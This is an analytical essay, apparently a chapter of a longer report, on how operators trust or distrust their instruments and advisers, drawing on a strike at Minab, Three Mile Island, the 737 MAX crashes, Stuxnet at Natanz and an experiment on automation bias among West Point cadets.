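Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons adds little here. Directive 3000.09, in the 2023 version that Oliverio cites as current, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive governs weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets for people to approve, and the Tomahawks flew to coordinates that officers had created. A senior officer exercised human judgement at Minab by approving the list. The requirement as Oliverio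 describes it does not specify how much that officer must know or how long the decision should take.

### Honest mistake or failure of precaution

Human Rights Watch argued in March, before the reports of bypassed alerts, that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". After those reports, the law professor Adil Haque called the decision to go ahead "inexcusable". Their case is strong if CNN's sources are right. A commander who has read that a database entry needs checking, has time to check it and attacks anyway has chosen to accept the risk to the people in the building. That is different from making a factual mistake by relying on an entry without knowing it is old.

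The commanders could argue that the alerts were too general, because they showed that data were old but not that a particular building was a school. The alerts may also have appeared on so many records that officers saw them as routine. Analysts had to decide what to check first, and an attack on American forces from a site they had neglected would also have killed people. The analyst's specific note from 2019 never reached the commanders. The US official who spoke to CNN described several layers of possible missteps. Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten people to one before the war.

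That defence is a reasonable answer to the charge that commanders should have known about this school, but a much weaker one to the charge that they should have expected some such mistake. Even if only one old record in 1,000 were wrong, a list of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Hindsight bias explains little here, because the alerts came before the strike and included a request for the check that would probably have revealed the school.

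A failure to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. According to Just Security, the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, which an outdated database entry does not establish. Human Rights Watch uses a lower standard that also counts serious violations committed recklessly. A commander can also be liable for consciously disregarding information that clearly indicates a violation, but Just Security thought this unlikely to apply unless somebody had warned commanders about the specific misclassification, not just about old data in general.

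American military law has a more fitting offence, dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough. Prosecutors would need to show that a particular person had a duty to verify the data, knew or should have known of that duty, and failed to carry it out. The bypassed alerts would help prove that knowledge. The case against any one officer would still depend on whether an alert appeared on the entry for this building, and on whether that officer could have postponed strikes on unchecked sites.

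## Civil accidents with a known precursor: Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX

Sailors on the USS *Gettysburg* knew about its IFF faults but did not tell the next watch. A power company, an airline and their suppliers have made similar mistakes, though they had more time to correct them. The 1979 accident that wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, began much like an event at another plant 18 months earlier. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia the morning after another crew had landed the same aircraft with the same fault. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, although its airline had received a warning.

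### The light on the panel

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the water around its core grew hotter and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to release some of the pressure and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds after the pumps stopped, but it stuck open. For the next 2 hours and 22 minutes, it drained cooling water from a core that was still producing heat.

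A light on their panel led the operators to believe that the relief valve had closed. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The light would have looked the same whether or not the valve closed, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of the valve's position. The plant's owners had installed the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier.

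Other instruments gave better evidence, but the operators found a different explanation for each.

| What the operators saw | What was causing it | How they took it |
|---|---|---|
| The light showed the valve's power was off | The signal to close had gone out | The valve had closed |
| The drain pipe below the valve was hot | Water and steam were escaping through it | A small leak they already knew about, and leftover heat |
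| The water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls pressure, was rising | Steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the tank | The system had too much water |
| Water was collecting in the bottom of the reactor building | The tank below the valve had overflowed | Water of unknown origin, possibly radioactive, that they should stop pumping out |
| The main cooling pumps shook violently | They were pumping steam as well as water | The pumps might break, so the operators turned them off |

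The drain pipe's temperature was the most direct check on the valve. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F was a sign that the valve was open. But a valve on that line had been leaking for weeks, and William Zewe, the shift supervisor, was used to readings of about 198°F. When he saw a reading of around 230°F, he thought the pipe was still cooling after the valve had opened normally. The temperature reached 285°F.

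Some invented figures show how much less the operators could learn from a hot pipe because of the leak. Suppose a valve like this sticks open once in every 50 openings. If the pipe is normally cool, a hot reading several minutes later might be 30 times as likely with the valve open as with it closed, which raises the chance of an open valve from 2% to 38%. If an old leak keeps the pipe hot anyway, the reading might be only three times as likely, which raises the chance to 6%.

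Even a 6% chance that the valve was stuck was enough to justify closing the block valve, a second valve on the same line that the operators could reopen if they were wrong. If ignoring a stuck valve is 99 times as bad as closing the block valve unnecessarily, they should close it whenever the chance of a stuck valve is above 1%.

The crew closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., and accounts differ on why. The reactor manufacturer's representative recalled asking about the valve during a telephone conference shortly after six. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas. In the first two explanations, the question came from someone who had not spent two hours explaining away the readings.

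### The emergency pumps

The operators also overrode equipment that was working. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within a few minutes the operators had cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They saw the water level in the pressuriser rising, and they had been trained never to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control.

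The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the emergency cooling pumps alone. Within a few minutes, the operators had both trusted a misleading light and distrusted a sound safety system, so telling them to trust the system less would have been poor advice.

The operators' first decision to cut the flow of cooling water is easy to understand. They had never seen the water level rise while the pressure fell, in the plant or in a simulator. More than 100 alarms went off, the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour behind. Their decision to keep the flow low after water began collecting in the building is harder to defend, since that water had to be coming from somewhere. Little radiation escaped, but the metal casing of 90% of the fuel rods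 failed, and the commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more.

### What Davis-Besse could have taught them

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. Pressure fell, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. Someone closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at 9% of full power, against 97% at Three Mile Island, so there was much less heat to remove and no serious harm resulted. Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, later wrote about both events and defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

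Several people understood how lucky that was. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memorandum that if the plant had been at full power, fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at another utility analysed the same combination of rising level and falling pressure and sent his work to both organisations. Neither passed these warnings on to the plants. Babcock & Wilcox also knew that relief valves had stuck open nine times before at plants with its reactors, but had not told its customers.

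Knowing that the valves could stick would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island only a little, because one had already stuck. They had not learned that the water level in the pressuriser can rise while the reactor is losing water. Knowing this would have removed their main reason for cutting the flow of cooling water.

A circular from Ohio might still not have reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Reports from other plants sometimes took months to get to the right person there, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on these reports. A new line in the emergency procedure, telling operators to keep the pumps running whatever the pressuriser level, would have been more likely to reach them. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer had asked for clear instructions of this kind 13 months before the accident.

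### One sensor on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has a function called MCAS, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System. It uses the aircraft's *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. When the reading was high and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots could stop it by moving the stabiliser back with an electric trim switch on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch.

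MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, and a single false reading was enough to activate it. According to AirInsight, which reproduces findings from the Indonesian accident report, Boeing treated the loss of one sensor and a false reading as independent events and considered the combination too improbable to matter.

The aircraft that became Lion Air Flight 610 first showed faulty flight data on 26 October 2018, on a flight from China to Indonesia. Engineers replaced its left angle sensor in Bali two days later. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that a workshop had miscalibrated the replacement during an earlier repair, so it read about 21 degrees too high. The test after installation did not reveal the error.

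### The crew who landed and what they wrote down

That evening another Lion Air crew flew the aircraft from Bali to Jakarta. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off as they left the ground and did not stop. MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly. The crew eventually noticed that the stabiliser was moving without their command and turned off its electric motor with two cut-out switches. For the rest of the flight, they moved the stabiliser by hand with a wheel in the cockpit.

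They had found a remedy, but the next crew did not learn of it. FlightGlobal reports that the captain entered three problems in the maintenance log and left out the stick shaker because he thought it was a symptom of the others. He also left out the runaway stabiliser and the use of the cut-out switches. The log concentrated on differences in speed and altitude readings, according to Leeham News' *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report*. The Indonesian investigators thought it "highly unusual" that he had continued to Jakarta with the stick shaker active.

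He reported what he believed was wrong with the aircraft and, as is common, left out the stick shaker because his diagnosis seemed to explain it. An engineer who read only that the airspeeds disagreed would check the airspeed system. An engineer who also read that the stabiliser had moved by itself and that a stall warning had sounded for the whole flight would have had good reason to suspect the angle sensor and keep the aircraft on the ground.

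Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 the next morning with 189 people on board. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous flight's trouble. MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were up. The crew extended the flaps again, which kept MCAS from acting for almost three minutes. But their manuals did not mention MCAS, so they could not have known why the trouble had eased. After they retracted the flaps a second time, they countered 21 nose-down commands in just over five minutes and never used the cut-out switches.

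The first officer meanwhile asked air traffic control what altitude its radar showed. This was sensible, but the altitude on a controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's own transponder, so it was not independent evidence. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter than the captain's had been. About a minute later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

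The log entry was one failure among many. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors. Still, a line in the log saying that the cut-out switches had stopped the nose-down movement would have shown this crew the one action they never tried.

### The warning and the second crash

This time the US Federal Aviation Administration passed on the lesson quickly, ordering a change to the flight manual within ten days of the crash. Its emergency directive warned that one angle sensor reading falsely high could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash, and it referred pilots to the cut-out switches. The records of the aircraft later flown as Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 list the directive as complied with.

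Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight second by second. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one never went above 15.3 in those first moments. In the table, a lower stabiliser setting means the tail is pushing the nose further down.

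| Time since the left sensor failed | What happened | Stabiliser setting (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min 0 s | The stick shaker starts, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings become too low | 5.6 |
| 0 min 39 s | The autopilot engages at the third attempt and stays on for about half a minute | falls to 4.6 |
| 1 min 16 s | With the flaps up, MCAS pushes the nose down for 9 seconds | 2.1 |
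| 1 min 38 s | MCAS acts again, and the captain trims back | 2.3 |
| 1 min 54 s | The crew turn off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 3 min 3 s | The first officer tries the hand wheel and cannot move the stabiliser | 2.3 |
| 4 min 27 s | The crew have turned the electric trim back on | 2.3 |
| 4 min 37 s | MCAS acts for the last time, for 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 5 min 0 s | The recording ends with the aircraft diving at about 500 knots | |

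The aircraft hit a field southeast of the city, and all 157 people died.

### Why knowing was not enough

The crew must have known the remedy. The first officer, who was 25 and had 361 flying hours, suggested the cut-out switches 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, and the crew used them almost at once. When MCAS sent another nose-down command five seconds later, the stabiliser did not move.

But the switches only stopped further movement. The stabiliser stayed at 2.3 units, where it was already forcing the nose down. The switches had also disabled the electric trim, which left the pilots to move the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. That had worked for the crew flying to Jakarta, but air pushes harder on the stabiliser as speed rises, which makes the wheel harder to turn. Flight 302 was flying at 332 knots when the crew used the switches and soon passed its limit of 340. The pilots pulled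 on the control columns with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

The Ethiopian crew's decision to turn the electric trim back on was reasonable, since nothing else had worked. Their mistake was to make only two very short nose-up corrections with it. The Lion Air captain had kept his aircraft flying for five minutes with corrections that often lasted five to seven seconds, and the crew on that aircraft's previous flight had used the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian crew needed to do both, first bringing the stabiliser back with the electric trim and then switching the trim off.

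The crew was also dealing with the faulty sensor's other effects. It corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings, and the autopilot put the nose down because it was using the same bad data. The computer that managed speed stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, and the engines stayed near take-off power. There was no alert for this, only a display label that still read "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The emergency directive had listed several effects of a bad sensor, including the stick shaker and disagreeing airspeeds, but the crew had to make sense of them together within minutes of take-off.

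Investigators disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the pilots. The Ethiopian report gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US safety board, NTSB (2022), published its comments separately after the Ethiopians left them out of the final report. Its objection, described in NTSB (2023), was that the report paid too little attention to human performance. French investigators also published separate comments, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*.

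The American objection is partly justified. The crew left the engines at high power while an overspeed warning sounded, and pilots learn little about this part of the accident from a report that attributes everything to MCAS. But the captain had flown the MAX for only 103 hours, and his last simulator check took place four weeks before the Lion Air crash. He had probably never practised this failure with all its false warnings. Pilots who have only read a bulletin may know which switch to use but not what state the aircraft must be in before they use it.

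The cause of the sensor's failure is also in doubt. The sensor read normally until just after take-off and then went wrong within a second, so a bird could have hit it at that moment. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau lists fluctuating altitude readings in December and electrical faults in the last days before the crash, and argues that a bird strike cannot explain them. That is true, but those earlier problems prove little about why the sensor failed.

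After the first crash, regulators had less reason for confidence than the bulletin implied. They knew of two crews who had faced this fault without knowing about MCAS, and one had lost the aircraft. Nobody had shown that a warned crew would do much better. After the second crash, regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months while Boeing changed the design.

### From the cockpit to the firing decision

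The light at Three Mile Island has close military equivalents. A console may show that a ship has sent an IFF challenge when the ship's receiver cannot process the reply, or that a headquarters has sent an order to hold fire when the battery has not received it. Operators need to know whether each indicator shows a command or its result. Where they can see only the command, they can sometimes check it against something it should have changed. The Ethiopian investigators had to do this because the flight recorder did not record the position of the cut-out switches. They saw that the computer had commanded the stabiliser to move but it had not moved, and concluded that the switches were off.

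A warning about a faulty system also has to include what to do next, and that advice has to be tested under the conditions in which people will use it. A missile crew warned only that "the IFF may be unreliable" has even less guidance than the Ethiopian pilots had from the directive. The crew still need another way to identify aircraft, and it has to work at night, with the datalink down and only a minute to decide.

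An important limit of the comparison is that a pilot has no equivalent of holding fire. The aircraft keeps flying, and doing nothing about the trim is also a decision. But a pilot can often reverse an action, as the Lion Air crew did 21 times, so it is sensible to act on weak evidence. If losing the aircraft is 99 times as bad as turning off the electric trim for no reason, a 2% suspicion is enough to turn it off, provided the stabiliser is already in a safe position.

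The same 2% suspicion should affect a commander differently, because killing a civilian or a comrade cannot be undone. It lowers the estimated chance that the target is hostile, and it is usually a reason to wait and check. The planners of the strike on Minab had little to lose by waiting, but delay made things worse for the Ethiopian crew, whose plane kept gaining speed, making the wheel harder to turn.

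Neither difference is absolute. A Patriot crew can sometimes abort a missile in flight, and the Ethiopian pilots had only 23 seconds to reverse the last nose-down command. A ship's captain who may have a cruise missile a minute away is in some ways closer to those pilots than to the planners, because doing nothing may be fatal. He may not have time to work out what is wrong with the equipment, so he depends on what the previous watch wrote down.

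## A control system made to report that all was well: Natanz

Somebody deliberately made the control system at Iran's uranium enrichment plant near Natanz mislead its operators, unlike the light at Three Mile Island, which was misleading because of poor design. Malicious software now known as Stuxnet damaged the plant's machines at intervals while the readings sent to the control room stayed normal. Outside researchers recognised it only in 2010, more than two years after the first known version appeared. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, attributed it to the United States and Israel, citing anonymous officials. The US government had never admitted using a cyberweapon.

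Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin about a thousand times a second. Iran grouped them in cascades of 164, with 18 cascades to a module. A rotor can break if its speed or the gas pressure inside it goes wrong. Industrial controllers, small computers that run valves and motors, controlled both the speed and the pressure. They also supplied the readings on the screens, so operators monitored the centrifuges through the same devices that ran them.

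### What the operators saw

The first version of Stuxnet interfered with gas pressure. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while the real pressure rose. Any automatic alarm that relied on those readings would not have sounded.

A second version, which appeared in 2009, changed the rotors' speed. About once a month it either sped them up for 15 minutes or slowed them down and brought them back to normal speed over 50 minutes. Analysts disagree about how it hid this. According to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, by the security company Symantec, it played back normal speeds it had recorded earlier. Langner says that only the first version replayed readings, and that in the second the screens kept showing the last value because nothing was updating it. A rotor's speed is supposed to be constant, so a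 frozen number would have looked right.

Both accounts come from studying the code, not from records of what Iranian staff saw. The second version was built to deceive a monitoring program that Langner could not find in any photograph or video of the control rooms, though the plant may have used it elsewhere. The code is good evidence of what the attackers wanted the operators to see, but we can only infer that the operators saw it.

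Operators could probably see centrifuges dropping out, but not the change of speed that came first. A separate protection system shut off any centrifuge that vibrated too much and marked it with a grey dot on the screen, and the second version did not interfere with that system. Grey dots were not unusual. A 2008 press photograph shows Iran's president looking at a screen with two of them.

### What the inspectors saw

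The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, had cameras in the plant and regularly counted the centrifuges. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) describes footage of workers hauling out crate after crate of broken equipment. Between late 2009 and spring 2010, Iran dismantled more than 10% of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges, then brought in hundreds of new ones.

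In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) used the IAEA's counts to find where the problems were. The table shows cascade counts for two modules of 18 cascades each.

| Date of count | First module: enriching | Second module: enriching | Second module: under vacuum without uranium | Second module: centrifuges disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
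| August 2009 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 2010 | 17 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 2010 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of centrifuges ordinarily fail each year. At that rate the whole plant would lose about 450 centrifuges in six months, so a loss of 1,000 is only a little more than double that. The better sign of an unusual cause is that 11 cascades in one module went out of use within three months while the module next to it ran almost normally.

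The damage did not show clearly in the plant's production. Its output of enriched uranium rose during the worst three months, perhaps because staff quickly replaced broken machines in the cascades that mattered most. Later in 2010 the plant needed more uranium to produce the same output, which suggests the centrifuges were working less efficiently. Albright and colleagues could not say whether Stuxnet was the reason.

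The staff might also have heard the attack. Langner says that anyone experienced in the hall who had taken off their ear protection would have heard 164 rotors slow almost to a stop and speed up again. But he doubts that the rotors could brake suddenly, and Albright and colleagues calculate that they may have slowed by less than a fifth before the attack ended. The sound may therefore have been less obvious than Langner suggests.

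### How much of the damage was Stuxnet's

Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and Langner accepts that the problems of 2009 could have had a different cause. Albright and colleagues think a batch of badly made centrifuges in the second module is a possible cause, but they note that it does not explain why the machines ran for so long before failing. They call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, though they could not confirm that Natanz had the motor equipment it was written to attack.

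In November 2010 President Ahmadinejad said that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Six days earlier, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation had said that the virus had done no harm. Ahmadinejad had little reason to invent the damage, so his admission is good evidence that it occurred, though he may have understated it.

The dates do not agree either. The officials Sanger cites said that an attack in the summer of 2010 disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but IAEA inspectors recorded a loss of about that size around the previous winter. The officials may have misremembered the date or meant a second episode. The IAEA's counts are better evidence because inspectors made them at the time.

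Even those counts measure only how many machines Iran removed. Sanger reports that workers also removed centrifuges that had seemed to be working well, so some of the loss may have come from Iran's reaction. The effect of the first version is even less certain. In 2013, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues wrote in *Stuxnet 0.5* that its success was unknown, although the attackers' later change of method suggests it had not done all they wanted.

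### Why faulty parts came first

The Iranian centrifuge was an old and fragile design. Its operators had always lost machines, so they could blame the design for further losses, much as the crew at Three Mile Island could blame a leaking valve for a hot pipe. Iran also had thousands of spares, and operators who could replace a broken centrifuge within days had less reason to find out why it broke.

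The staff had heard of other kinds of sabotage. According to Sanger, the CIA had for years slipped Iran faulty parts and designs, and had tampered with imported power supplies so that they would blow up. Someone at Natanz who suspected sabotage would therefore have inspected the hardware first.

The normal readings also suggested that the rotors were breaking because they were badly made. If a malfunctioning controller had driven them too fast, the screens should have shown the wrong speed. They didn't, so an engineer could sensibly rule out an ordinary control fault. This reasoning fails only if the readings are false, and before Stuxnet hardly anyone had reason to consider that.

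One of the planners told Sanger they had expected Iran to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". Intercepted communications reportedly showed that the Iranians were mystified in 2008, partly because no two attacks were exactly alike. Sanger said in an interview excerpted by the Belfer Center that for the first couple of years the Iranians knew only that their centrifuges were failing. All this comes from the attackers' side, and officials describing a secret success may exaggerate how well the deception worked.

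### How a deceiver differs from a fault

A random fault usually leaves inconsistencies, like the mismatched missile counts at American command posts in June 1980. The software fault at Dhahran in 1991 gave the crew no sign of a problem, but nobody had designed it to reassure them. A deceiver chooses readings that the operator expects to see, and the easiest way to get them is to copy real ones.

A normal display is weaker evidence that machines are healthy if whatever is damaging them could also control the display. Suppose a display that has not been tampered with looks normal 99% of the time when the machines are healthy and 5% of the time when something is damaging them. A normal display is then about 20 times as likely when the machines are healthy as when they are being damaged. If there is a 10% chance that whatever is damaging the machines also controls the display, the ratio falls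 to about 7. If it certainly does, the ratio is 1 and the display is no evidence either way. More screens do not help if they all take their readings from one controller.

A record of accurate readings also offers little protection against false ones. The two speed attacks together lasted 65 minutes and recurred about every 54 days, so the speed readings were accurate more than 99.9% of the time. An engineer who compared the display with a hand-held instrument once a day, at random times, would have had only about a 26% chance of catching a false reading in a year. A separate instrument had to record continuously to catch false readings reliably.

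Deceivers can also limit the physical evidence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) suggests that the pressure attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious. Langner likewise thinks the attackers avoided catastrophic damage because it would have led Iranian engineers to the cause fairly easily.

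Replayed readings may still leave traces. Real pressure readings fluctuate, so software that looked for an exact repeat every 21 seconds would have found it. But the staff would have had to think of looking, and the same test would not have flagged a repeated rotor speed, because that speed was meant to be constant.

A commander deciding whether to attack also has to allow for the possibility that an enemy has altered the data inside an air defence system. In that case, a track whose speed, height and missing IFF reply all fit a missile may be no better supported than one that is only labelled a missile, because someone inventing a missile would make the details agree.

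### Weighing bad parts against false readings

The figures here are invented. Suppose an engineer at Natanz thinks there is a 1% chance that the readings are false and a 99% chance that the parts are bad. The staff install new centrifuges from a different batch, and these break too. If that would happen 20% of the time with bad parts (because the inspection missed a flaw) and 90% of the time with false readings, each such failure is 4.5 times as likely with false readings as with bad parts.

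| What the engineer learns | How many times likelier if the readings are false | Chance that the readings are false |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1% |
| Centrifuges break while the screens look normal | 1 | 1% |
| A checked replacement batch also breaks | 4.5 | 4% |
| Two more checked batches break | 4.5 × 4.5 | 48% |
| A separate sensor records a speed change that the screens do not show | 900 | 99.9% |

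The second row is the misleading one. The engineer should expect broken machines and normal screens from either bad parts or a successful deception, so the combination favours neither explanation.

The 48% assumes that each batch was an independent test. If the cause was a weak design or poor assembly, every batch would share it, and the second and third failures would add little to the 4%. Trying more parts could therefore leave the engineer anywhere between 4% and 48%. The separate sensor would settle the question from either figure, since it would raise even the original 1% to 90%.

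A separate sensor is worth fitting even if the engineer thinks sabotage is unlikely. If false readings would lead to the loss of another 1,000 centrifuges, a 4% chance that the readings are false means an expected loss of 40 centrifuges, which would cost far more than speed sensors on a few machines.

### Separate instruments and manual control

Natanz had ordinary automation, without AI. Adding AI to a plant gives its operators another source of readings and advice that may be wrong. The main official guidance on adding AI to such systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and partners in six countries.

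CISA wants plants to train staff to check an AI system's output against other readings, such as vibration, temperature and voltage, and against their own senses. Natanz most needed this check, but it works only if the sensors do not report through the controller they are meant to check. CISA also recommends software that looks for anomalies, which would catch many faults but would have found nothing wrong with a recording of normal operation.

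Plants should also be able to fall back on traditional automation or manual control, and staff need to keep the skills to use either. At Natanz, the attackers had taken over the traditional automation. The Symantec dossier warns that if the controller's usual code handled emergency shutdowns, operators who noticed the trouble could not have shut the machines down safely, because Stuxnet had suspended that code. Manual control works as a fallback only if the operator's commands bypass the suspect device.

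CISA advises plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Both recommendations are sensible, but Natanz had people watching its screens throughout. A person who sees only what the controller reports can approve or reject its actions without learning that the report is false.

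CISA also warns that false alarms distract operators and can cause unnecessary shutdowns, and it tells plants to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real problems. A plant that installs many extra sensors to catch a rare deception will get more false alarms.

### The price of distrusting everything

Iran seems to have gone from suspecting its instruments too little to suspecting them too much. Sanger reports talk within the IAEA that the Iranians came to distrust them so much that they posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. This was slow and laborious, but it gave the control room a source of information that the automated controllers could not alter.

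Their other reactions did more harm. When a few centrifuges failed, staff shut down whole cascades of 164 to look for sabotage, and managers reportedly fired people. At a failure rate of 10% a year, a cascade loses a machine about every three weeks. If each loss meant a week's shutdown, the cascade would stand idle for nearly a third of the year even without an attack. Langner believes that one aim of Stuxnet was to make the Iranians think they could not understand their control systems. If so, general distrust was part of the intended damage.

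An operator cannot treat every normal reading as possibly false, because almost all of them are accurate and the plant cannot run without them. Investigating only when a cascade loses unusually many centrifuges takes much less work. If centrifuges failed independently at the ordinary rate, a plant with 54 cascades would see a cascade lose six or more in a month about twice a year. Staff could use separate instruments to check any cascade that reached that threshold, and trust the screens the rest of the time. An attacker who knew the rule could stay below the threshold, but only by breaking fewer machines.

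## What experiments show about when people doubt a system

An accident can show that somebody trusted a system too much or too little, but not how common that mistake is. Experiments can measure this, because researchers decide which advice will be wrong and count how many people follow it. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues published one of the few such experiments on a military group, comparing future American army officers with civilians of similar age and education.

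### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took a test that Horowitz and Kahn had given to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The cadets' course director had invited 529 cadets. The comparison group was the 702 adults in the 2022 study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

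Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten scored rounds, with either 10 or 7 seconds to answer and some features partly or fully hidden. An adviser then gave an opinion, and they could keep their answer or change it.

The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right. Combining these three choices gave eight conditions. In a ninth, no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

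Kahn and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a participant changed an answer to match wrong advice from the algorithm, and as algorithm aversion when a participant did not change an answer to match right advice. Both measures used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | 1,592 | 516 |
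| Changed to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change to match right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following the algorithm when it was wrong (95% confidence interval) | 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4% to 12.1%) |

The last row is the most useful because the percentages above it also count rounds in which the advice was right. It comes from a statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, knowledge of AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex. In that model, a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about 61% lower than a civilian's, with a 95% interval of 19% to 81% lower. The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain because cadets made only 20 errors.

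The aversion figures are much harder to interpret. The number of rounds in the table is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figures seem to include people who already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change. If half the advice was correct, about 90% of people who received correct advice kept their answer, and many of them must have been correct from the start. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in a first answer. Their finding that aversion was far more common than over-reliance is therefore doubtful.

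It's also unclear whether the cadets were as averse as the public. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. If the cadets also started with more right answers in the scored rounds, fewer of their answers needed correcting. Leaving answers unchanged at the same rate as the public would then mean that the cadets accepted needed corrections more often.

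### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions made the cadets more discerning, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. Of the 236, 33 answered both quiz questions about it correctly, compared with 25 of about 9,000 people in the earlier survey. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but less likely to believe that it is more accurate than people.

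However, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for being at West Point. If knowledge of AI explained the gap between the cadets and the public, better-informed people within each group should also have done better. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, in having been selected by West Point, and perhaps in how seriously they took the task. They took the survey three years later, when AI tools were much more familiar. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap.

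The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the text described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of the time, compared with 4.6%), and whether the adviser was human made little difference. The public group responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in most workplaces, but it could not help the cadets here because the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one.

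That design also makes it less clear that participants showed "bias", because the text did not say how often the adviser was right. Somebody who assumed that an extensively tested algorithm was right nine times in ten had a fair reason to follow it, though anyone who knew that its advice was right only half the time should have ignored it. Participants could not find out how accurate it was, because they got feedback only in the practice rounds, before any adviser appeared.

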